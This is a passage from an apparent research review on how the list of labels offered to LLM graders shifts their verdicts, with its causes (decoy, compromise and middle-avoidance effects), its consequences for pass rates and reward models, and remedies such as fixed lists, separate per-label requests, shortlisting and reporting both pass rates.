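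Adding the label "partly correct" can lead a grader to read "correct" as "fully correct". If this is why the odds among the other labels move, adding a label that gives no information about what the others mean should have no effect, and giving the model the same full definitions with both the original and the longer list should remove the shift.

The first prediction failed in Jev, since a news topic gives no information about the difference between two kinds of bank message, so something besides a change of meaning must cause the shifts there. Rajput and colleagues replaced the label names with neutral ones such as "Option 37", and the shifts were as large as before, so the names can't be the whole cause. The labels kept their meaning, however, because the descriptions still used the original wording.

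None of the grader studies described earlier tested the second prediction by giving identical definitions with and without a middle label. The test may also be harder to run than it looks. Khan and colleagues cite Azizi and colleagues (2026), who showed that models of this kind rely more on a label's name than on its written definition. Such a grader could apply "correct" more strictly when "partly correct" is also an option, even if the definition of "correct" hasn't changed.

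Li and Chen tested a five-level sentiment scale, which is closer to a list of grades. They removed some levels and used the full-scale probabilities to predict the accuracy on the rest. All four predictions were within 0.8 percentage points of the actual accuracy. We would expect larger errors if removing levels had greatly changed the meaning of the others, unless the mistakes happened to cancel out. The test doesn't show whether the odds between the remaining levels changed.

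### Human choices as a model

Language models learn from text written by people, and developers often train them further on human preferences, so they might have learned the attraction and compromise effects too.

Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, tested this by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters for six jobs. For a nursing job, one candidate had 3 years' experience in clinical decision-making and 6 in patient care, and the other had 6 and 3. They told the models that the two skills were equally important. A third candidate, the decoy, had 2 and 5 years, so the first candidate had more experience than the decoy in both skills, but the second had more only in clinical decision-making.

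They averaged the results over all six orders of the candidates, because both models strongly favored some positions or letters. For GPT-3.5 they read the probabilities directly, and for GPT-4 they collected 100 answers per order. Adding the decoy violated regularity by making the target more likely to be chosen for all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and for five with GPT-4. A warning in the prompt about decoys didn't remove the effect.

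The decoy's effect depended on how it compared with the two candidates, as it does for people. A decoy that was worse than the competitor helped the competitor instead, and one that was worse than both candidates had little effect, so the longer list alone doesn't explain the models' choices. In GPT-3.5, the target also gained more when the decoy had the same gender, even though gender was irrelevant to the job.

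GPT-4 also showed signs of the compromise effect, and GPT-3.5 showed weaker ones. For example, GPT-4 chose a candidate with 3 and 6 years more often when the addition of a candidate with 1 and 8 years made the first candidate the middle option. When the new candidate was the most balanced of the three, the target's probability dropped sharply. "Partly correct" is a similar middle option between "correct" and "incorrect". But a drop in the target's probability is compatible with independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because the competitor's probability may have dropped by the same factor.

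An earlier study, *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), looked at where such habits might come from by comparing models before and after instruction tuning, which uses sample requests and answers to teach a model to follow instructions. The models chose between products such as phones and cars, each with a price and a quality rating. The study's score is the target product's share of choices with a decoy minus its share without one.

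| Model | Instruction-tuned? | Target is the expensive product | Target is the cheaper product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | No | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| DaVinci-002 | Yes | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| DaVinci-003 | Yes, with human feedback | −0.02 | +0.08 |
| T5 | No | +0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5 | Yes | −0.18 | +0.20 |
| Mistral | No | +0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | Yes | +0.24 | −0.03 |

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces or strengthens human-like biases. Their evidence is much clearer for the other two biases they tested, which concern guaranteed rewards and believable arguments, than for decoys. Only three of the eight decoy scores for tuned models are above zero.

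The negative scores can also come from choosing by position or at random. The researchers used every order of the options, so a model that always picks the last one chooses the target half the time from two products and a third of the time from three, which gives a score of −0.17. A model that picks at random gets the same score. GPT-3 DaVinci picked the last option almost every time. A rise from −0.17 toward zero after tuning may therefore mean only that the model has learned to compare the products and reject the decoy. The score has to be above zero to show an attraction effect.

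GPT-4 scored +0.38 when the target was the expensive product and +0.05, which wasn't statistically significant, when the target was the cheaper one. The prompts included one unrelated example of a choice, because GPT-4 sometimes refused to choose without it. There was no untuned version to compare it with, so the scores don't show how tuning affected GPT-4.

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested 12 models, including the newer GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Pro, in about 140,000 trials. Every question offered a standard product and a premium one. The description of the situation varied, such as whether the buyer was replacing something routinely or treating themselves. Because there were always two options, the study doesn't test whether newer models respond to decoys or to an added label.

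It does show that newer models are still sensitive to context. Every model chose the premium product more often when the situation suggested pleasure than when it suggested practicality, on average more than twice as often. Larger models weren't consistently less affected, and written reasoning didn't reduce the effect in the four models tested with it. Some of this sensitivity is reasonable, since a person who wants a treat may well prefer the premium product.

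Sun and colleagues also checked whether the models' choices changed for the same reason as people's. According to the theory they tested, thinking of a purchase as a treat makes people care less about price and more about quality. Only 26 percent of the combinations of model and situation showed both changes, and 12 percent showed the opposite of both. A model can therefore make the same choice as a person without weighing the options in the same way. Similarly, GPT-4's preference for the target in the hiring study resembles people's but could have another cause.

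Jev showed no attraction effect, but the similar labels that Rajput and colleagues added weren't plainly worse versions of the wrong label, so they weren't true decoys. The researchers leave experiments with decoys and compromises to future work.

### Graders that avoid the extremes

A grader might also move answers because it tends to choose scores near the middle of a scale. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) found this tendency in GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*. The models scored 597 clock drawings from a test that doctors use to screen for cognitive impairment, on a scale from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Human raters had placed about 100 drawings at each level.

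GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that should have had a 0. It gave a 4 to 60 of the 100 that should have had a 5, and a 5 to only 22 of them. Some errors toward the center are unavoidable, because a mistake at the end of a scale can only go inward. GPT-5 scored 34.0 percent of drawings too close to the center, compared with 25.6 percent for an image model trained on human-scored drawings. But the image model was also more accurate overall, which would itself reduce the number of such mistakes.

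Zhang and colleagues argue that GPT-5 can recognize extreme cases but tends to avoid extreme scores. Its scores at the low end of the scale support this, since it gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings that deserved it and to only 2 of the 100 that deserved a 1. At the high end, though, it gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that deserved a 4 and to only 22 of those that deserved a 5. If GPT-5 were only avoiding top scores, it would still have given more of them to the better drawings, so it seems to have had trouble telling the two groups apart.

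Adding 30 scored drawings to the prompt helped GPT-5 most at level 5, the top of the scale, where it recognized 52 percent of the drawings, up from 22. At level 0, it recognized 41 percent, up from 35. Removing the medical language from the original prompt lowered recognition at level 5 to 5 percent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models learned from the human ratings used in training to avoid extremes, but they didn't test this.

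These results come from one fixed list, so they aren't evidence of menu dependence. A grader can be biased toward the middle and still satisfy IIA. Suppose it gives a perfect drawing a 4 with probability 0.60 and a 5 with probability 0.22. If removing the score of 2 leaves the ratio between 4 and 5 at 60 to 22, the grader is biased toward 4, but its bias doesn't depend on the list.

The grader's preference is menu-dependent if it is tied to whichever labels are at the ends of the list. For example, adding a 6 might make the grader more willing to give a 5, because 5 would no longer be the top label. That would violate regularity.

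A tendency to choose the middle of a numerical scale doesn't extend to every kind of middle label. Some graders rarely answered "tie" or "conflicting".

### Which causes can the experiments separate?

Joint reading is compatible with all the other causes. A model can compare similar labels, reinterpret "correct" or react to a decoy only if its score for each label depends on the other labels in the list. So finding that a model reads the list jointly doesn't explain why adding a particular label moved the odds the way it did.

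For Jev, the result with the unrelated label shows that neither simple rescaling nor a change of meaning fully explains why the other labels move. The result with the paraphrase shows that labels with the same meaning take probability from each other. The hiring study separates a decoy effect from a general reaction to a third option, but it tested only two older models and described candidates with only a few numbers.

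The experiments can't yet separate the causes for "partly correct", because competition, a stricter reading of "correct" and a preference for the middle would all move borderline answers to the new label. A researcher could compare the effects of adding "partly correct", an unrelated label, or a level beyond one end of the scale, using the same answers and identical definitions. If the unrelated label shifts the odds as much as "partly correct" does, the meaning of the middle label probably isn't the main cause. If the label previously at the end of the scale is chosen more often only when it is no longer last, avoidance of extremes is the better explanation. In an open model such as Laya, the researcher could also test joint reading directly by blocking the new option's influence on the other options' internal states and checking whether the shift disappears.

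## What does menu dependence do to scores and rankings, and how can it be limited?

Suppose an operator automatically passes an answer when its probability of "correct" is at least 0.80, a threshold chosen when the grader had two labels. The operator then adds "partly correct". If a tenth of the probability goes to the new label and the grader satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), an answer at 0.85 drops to 0.765 and no longer passes. Lowering the threshold to 0.72 would correct for this in answers that lose a tenth, but the share that goes to "partly correct" varies between answers, so no single threshold can replace the old one.

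Under IIA, the operator can recover the 0.85 by rescaling the two outer labels. If the grader is menu-dependent, a shift remains after rescaling, and the operator can't correct for it without knowing its size and direction on each answer.

Adding a label can change rankings even if the grader makes no mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions. Model A gets 50 fully right, 30 half right and 20 wrong, and model B gets 60, 5 and 35. If a two-label grader passes half-right answers, A wins by 80 to 65. If a three-label grader gives half-right answers their own label and only "correct" counts as a pass, B wins by 60 to 50. Pass rates from the two graders therefore aren't directly comparable. Crossovers would add errors that the totals don't show.

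### Several acceptable ratings, one choice

Operators often choose a grader by checking how well it agrees with human raters, who also have to pick from a list. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a rater finds more than one rating acceptable. For instance, a comment may be toxic on one reading of the instructions and harmless on another. They use the term "response set" for all the ratings a person would accept. Under forced choice, the person can report only one of them.

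For a yes-or-no question, let a be the share of raters who accept only "yes", b the share who accept both ratings, and f the fraction of the second group who say "yes" when forced. Then

P(yes) = a + f × b.

If 60 percent of raters choose "yes" when they must pick one rating, it could be because 60 percent accept only "yes" and nobody accepts both "yes" and "no". The same result could occur if 30 percent accept only "yes", 60 percent accept both, and half of those who accept both choose "yes". Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover response sets (all the ratings a rater accepts) from forced choices unless the instructions specify how to rate every item for which both ratings are reasonable, for example by telling raters to choose "Maybe".

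When two labels are both reasonable, graders and people who must pick one may choose differently. Suppose people find both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable for a comment but choose "not toxic" when forced. One grader also finds both reasonable but chooses "toxic" when forced, while a second accepts only "not toxic". The second grader matches the forced human rating. But a website that wants to remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic needs the first grader, because it finds the same ratings reasonable as people do.

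The researchers tested nine commercial language models as graders on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. They then used the graders to filter content and to estimate how common a property is. Graders chosen by agreement with forced ratings performed up to 31 percent worse than those chosen by comparing response sets.

In an earlier version of the study, which tested eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with the forced human ratings of toxicity. But its filtering decisions were 30 percent less consistent with people's than those of Mistral Small, which ranked seventh of the eight on the forced ratings. The graders also handled borderline cases differently. When they rated the fluency of summaries, the probability that a grader who chose the negative rating would also have accepted the positive one ranged from 0.10 to 0.53.

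The results of Guerdan and colleagues depend on how often a person who chose the negative rating would also have accepted the positive one. They had to assume this probability because the data sets contained only forced human ratings, and they tried a range of values based on the graders' own behavior. The 31 percent loss was the largest they found, not a typical one. When the assumed probability was below about 0.2 to 0.3, choosing graders with a measure that compares the full distribution of forced ratings worked nearly as well as using response sets. On one task, about whether one sentence follows from another, choosing with a standard forced-choice measure gave the best grader.

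The study shows that a grader can look worse than other graders only because it resolves half-right cases differently from people. It doesn't test IIA, because it compares ways of answering rather than lists with and without a label.

### Training on forced choices

If developers train a chatbot on choices from a list, errors in how they interpret those choices can affect its behavior. Xu and colleagues showed this with a reward model that scored GPT-3.5's responses above GPT-4's although most annotators preferred GPT-4's. The reason is easiest to see in a formula. Suppose a share p of annotators prefer the GPT-4 style, and each query has one GPT-3.5 response and n equally good GPT-4 responses. Fitting Luce's formula gives scores r that satisfy

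exp( r(GPT-3.5) − r(GPT-4) ) = n × (1 − p) / p.

With p = 0.70 and one response from each model, the right side is 0.43 and GPT-4 scores higher. With three GPT-4 responses, the right side is 1.29 and GPT-3.5 scores higher by 0.25. In this three-response case, the ranking is wrong whenever more than half but fewer than three-quarters of annotators prefer GPT-4.

The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior. In Xu and colleagues' version, the best possible chatbot multiplies each response's original probability by exp(D × r / β), where r is the response's score, D is the number of recorded choices and β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If D / β is 10, a score advantage of 0.25 multiplies the odds of the less popular style by about 12, so a small error in the scores can change the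 chatbot's behavior a lot.

The same could happen with labels. Suppose 40 of 100 raters call an answer "correct", 30 call it "incorrect" and 30 call it "wrong". Luce's formula gives the labels strengths of 4, 3 and 3, so it predicts that 57 percent would choose "correct" if the only alternative were "incorrect". A developer who rewarded answers with a predicted majority for "correct" would reward this one, although 60 of the 100 raters failed it. In this example, merging the two synonyms before fitting the model would solve the problem.

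Comparing only two responses at a time avoids the problem in the usual training method, but Xu and colleagues found that two alternatives, inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration, can fail badly even with ordinary pairs.

Another weakness of pairwise comparisons is that people can't always decide between the two options. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish two reasons. Someone choosing whether a runaway trolley spares their mother or 1,000 strangers is torn between strong priorities, while someone choosing between an old sandwich and a plastic bag doesn't care about either. Standard models treat both cases as noise around a single preference.

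Flanigan and Si simulated people whose priorities each concerned one feature of the options. A learning program chose which pairs to ask them about and treated every answer as a noisy preference. But when the simulated people were undecided, they answered at random, followed a fixed bias, or applied their priorities in a set order. The program then learned much less accurately by some measures and slightly less accurately by others. When people could report that they were undecided, the program needed considerably fewer questions, even if they didn't say whether the reason was conflict or indifference.

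The simulation supports offering "tie" or "unsure", but it involved no real people. A real annotator may also choose "unsure" to avoid thinking, which would make the label less informative. The simulation also doesn't show that adding "unsure" leaves the balance between the other labels unchanged.

### Keep one list and report it

The easiest remedy is to grade every system with the same list of labels and publish that list with the definitions, the prompt and the grader's version. If the operator later changes the list, they need to regrade old answers before comparing them with new ones. Using one list prevents score differences caused by grading systems with different lists, but the grader is still menu-dependent, so the chosen list may benefit one system more than another.

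Reports need to publish the labels exactly as the model received them, because a report that paraphrased them and printed only the definitions could omit the text that most affected the answers. In *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026), deleting every definition left accuracy unchanged for three versions of Laya and for prompted language models, because the label names mostly determined the answers. Another system, Von, returned the same probabilities whatever the labels were called.

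*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) measured the effects of other design choices. Ten models rated the toxicity and sentiment of sentences on four numerical scales. After all ratings were converted to a 1-to-7 scale, changing the original scale alone shifted a grader's average error by up to 0.93 points. Graders using −3 to 3 overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average, perhaps because 0 suggests "neutral" rather than the middle of the scale. Most errors were smaller, with an average deviation from human ratings of 0.11 points.

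The same models also marked 600 answers to hard exam questions as correct or incorrect, with the right answer supplied, and were 96.5 percent accurate on average. Their leniency was the share of their mistakes that were undeserved passes. More detailed prompts lowered it by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. If the number of mistakes stays the same, lower leniency means fewer undeserved passes and more undeserved fails, both of which lower the pass rate. A 28.9-point drop in leniency would lower the pass rate by about 2 points if a grader made mistakes on 3.5 percent of answers, and by almost 12 points if it made mistakes on 20 percent.

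The accuracy figure is probably too high, because the graders' own verdicts served as the answer key wherever at least 90 percent of them agreed. Neither experiment added just one label to an otherwise fixed list, so the shifts aren't estimates of menu dependence. They are still a reason to publish the grader's full design with any pass rate.

### Change the question

A rater can mark every label that reasonably applies (a "response set") instead of choosing one. The operator then decides how to treat answers marked both "correct" and "incorrect", depending on whether it is worse to wrongly pass an answer or wrongly fail it. Guerdan and colleagues recommend this when the instructions can't settle every case. It takes no more computing, though people may need longer to rate each item. If single-label ratings already exist, it may be enough to collect both kinds of rating for a small sample.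 In Guerdan and colleagues' experiments, 100 items rated both ways were enough to choose graders almost as well as complete response sets did.

Letting the rater mark every acceptable label removes one source of menu dependence, because accepting "partly correct" no longer requires rejecting "correct". But the rater still sees the whole list, and may become stricter about "correct" when "partly correct" appears on it. None of the experiments tested whether the marks on the old labels stay the same when a label is added.

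Another approach removes menu dependence between the outer labels by splitting the grading into two separate requests. In the first, the grader chooses whether an answer is closer to correct or to incorrect. In the second, it rates how close the answer is, or how sure it is of its choice. As long as the first request never mentions the levels of strength, adding a level can't affect the choice between correct and incorrect, apart from run-to-run noise.

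No study seems to have tested this method on a grader. It takes two requests per answer, and the list of strengths can also have menu effects. It also makes the grader choose a direction for claims with conflicting evidence. The operator could add "evenly balanced" to the second list and discard the direction whenever the grader chooses that label, but should then report how many directions they discarded.

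Scoring each label separately goes further. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026) describes a version for clinical questions. The model judges separately whether each candidate answer is correct, and the researchers read the probabilities of "true" and "false". They then rescale the "true" probabilities to add up to 1 over all the candidates. However, their sample prompt refers to "the complete candidate set", so a model given such a prompt can still react to an added candidate.

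Removing menu dependence requires each request to mention only one label. If the resulting probabilities are then rescaled to sum to 1, the odds between two labels stay the same, but adding a third label lowers both probabilities and can push them below a fixed threshold. Leaving the probabilities unscaled avoids this. In Jev, the ratio between two labels hardly changed when separate yes/no questions were used, but accuracy fell by 8.7 percentage points.

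For grades on a scale, the operator can ask "Is the answer at least partly correct?" and "Is the answer fully correct?" in separate requests. The operator can then add "mostly correct" as another question without changing the existing ones. The operator also needs a rule for what to do if the grader gives contradictory results, such as judging an answer fully correct but not at least partly correct.

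### Change the order or shorten the list

Averaging over different label orders reduces the effect of position, and it also reduces run-to-run noise because it combines several requests. But every request contains the same labels, so any influence that "partly correct" has on the other two labels in every order remains in the average.

Even for order effects, mitigation can bring only modest gains. When Song and colleagues reversed the options in 1,700 exam questions, version 1.14 of Jev lost 113 correct answers and gained 120, and another 176 answers changed from one wrong option to another. Taking the most common answer from eight orders raised accuracy slightly but required eight times as many requests, and the answer was often wrong even when all eight orders produced the same one.

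Shortening the list is more promising for classifiers with many labels. *AdaMenu* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds a separate list for each text. It finds up to 50 labeled examples that share words with the text and adds up the match scores for each label. It then adds labels to the list, starting with the highest-scoring, until they account for 95 percent of the total score, always keeping between 2 and 26 labels. A decision model chooses among these labels, presented in random order, in a single request.

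They tested six decision models on four sets of 77 to 1,016 labels. On the three smaller sets, accuracy ranged from 0.5 points lower to 7.2 points higher than with the full list, and the improvement was statistically significant in 9 of 15 comparisons. Jev's gains were less than 1 point, but its price per 1,000 texts fell from 7–16 cents to about 2 cents.

A label left off the shortlist can't affect the choice. The right label was on the shortlist for 98 to 99 percent of texts in the smaller sets, but for only 86 percent of job titles in the set of 1,016. The method also needs labeled examples, which a new classifier may not have.

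AdaMenu can prevent an unrelated label from changing the odds between the other labels, because it usually leaves such a label off the list. It doesn't prevent a similar label on the list from changing those odds. It also makes thresholds harder to set, since one text may get a list of 2 labels and another a list of 26, and a probability of 0.80 may not mean the same thing on both. Yan and colleagues measured accuracy and cost, but not how the odds between labels changed.

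They also tested a fixed tree of labels, in which the model first chooses a broad topic and then a label within it. Adding a label to one branch leaves the lists in the other branches unchanged, which limits menu dependence. But the model was 17 to 31 points less accurate with the tree than with the full list, largely because a wrong first choice rules out the right label.

Runoff, the method in *Consider, Then Choose*, scores each option alone to make a shortlist, then compares the options on it. Its choice doesn't depend on the order of the options, however many there are. With the language model Qwen3-8B, Runoff was at least as accurate as choosing from the full list at every list length tested on two data sets, though its advantage depended on the model and the data. It could reduce the influence of unlikely labels, but the shortlisted labels are still compared together, so each could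 still affect the choice among the others. In one experiment the shortlist had a minimum of three options, so a typical grader with three labels would keep them all.

Khan and colleagues tested the second step separately on Laya. They made shortlists from its probabilities on the full list and had it choose again from those. The best shortlist length raised accuracy by 0 to 2.6 points, and none of the gains was clearly different from zero. Laya was right 96 to 99 percent of the time when it had only two options, but the shortest lists left out the right label in 1 to 10 percent of cases.

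A knock-out tournament can also introduce menu effects. In *Chinese Decision* (2026), a model that can read 16 options at once shuffles a longer list into groups, and the two most probable options in each group advance. The final probabilities cover every label when there are 16, but only four finalists when there are 17, because the model then needs two groups. One added label can therefore change another label's probability a great deal, even if the model's preferences are stable. The researchers didn't measure the accuracy of their tournaments.

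| Remedy | Effect on menu dependence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one list and report it | None, but compared scores share the same list | Regrading old answers after a change |
| Mark every acceptable label | May reduce it; untested | More work for human raters |
| Direction first, strength second | Removes it for the direction, if the requests are separate | Two requests; forced guesses on balanced answers |
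| Score each label separately | Removes it if no request mentions another label | More requests; lower accuracy in Jev |
| Average over orders | None; reduces order effects and noise | Several requests per answer |
| Shortlist, then compare | Limits the influence of labels left off the shortlist | Sometimes drops the right label; lists differ between texts |

An operator who uses only three grades gains little from shortlisting and should usually keep one list, or use separate questions if the thresholds have to stay valid after later changes. Shortlisting suits a classifier with hundreds of labels, as long as the operator doesn't compare its probabilities between texts.

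### Reporting both pass rates

Operators who have to change a list of labels can grade the same answers with both the old and new lists. For example, a grader could mark 200 answers with two labels and then, in separate requests, mark them again with three.

| Two-label verdict | "Correct" on three labels | "Partly correct" | "Incorrect" on three labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92 | 28 | 4 | 124 |
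| Incorrect | 10 | 22 | 44 | 76 |
| Total | 102 | 50 | 48 | 200 |

The pass rate is 62 percent with two labels and 51 percent with three. The three-label rate would be 76 percent if "partly correct" also counted as a pass, and 68 percent if the operator dropped those answers. A reader who sees only one of these figures can't tell how the others would compare with a rival system's score.

Fourteen answers switched between the outer labels, 10 from "incorrect" to "correct" and 4 the other way. Suppose the operator also repeated the two-label run and found that 6 verdicts changed. Then 7 percent of verdicts switched when the label was added, compared with 3 percent when identical requests were repeated. If the difference isn't due to chance, adding the label caused some of the switches. The evidence that it made "correct" verdicts more likely is weaker, because a split at least as uneven as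 10 to 4 would occur about 18 percent of the time if switches in either direction were equally likely.

The published result could read: "Given two labels, the grader marked 62 percent of 200 answers correct. Given three, it marked 51 percent correct and 25 percent partly correct. Adding the third label moved ten answers from incorrect to correct and four from correct to incorrect. Six verdicts changed when we repeated the two-label run." Publishing the verdicts on each answer as well would let readers apply their own rule for partial credit.
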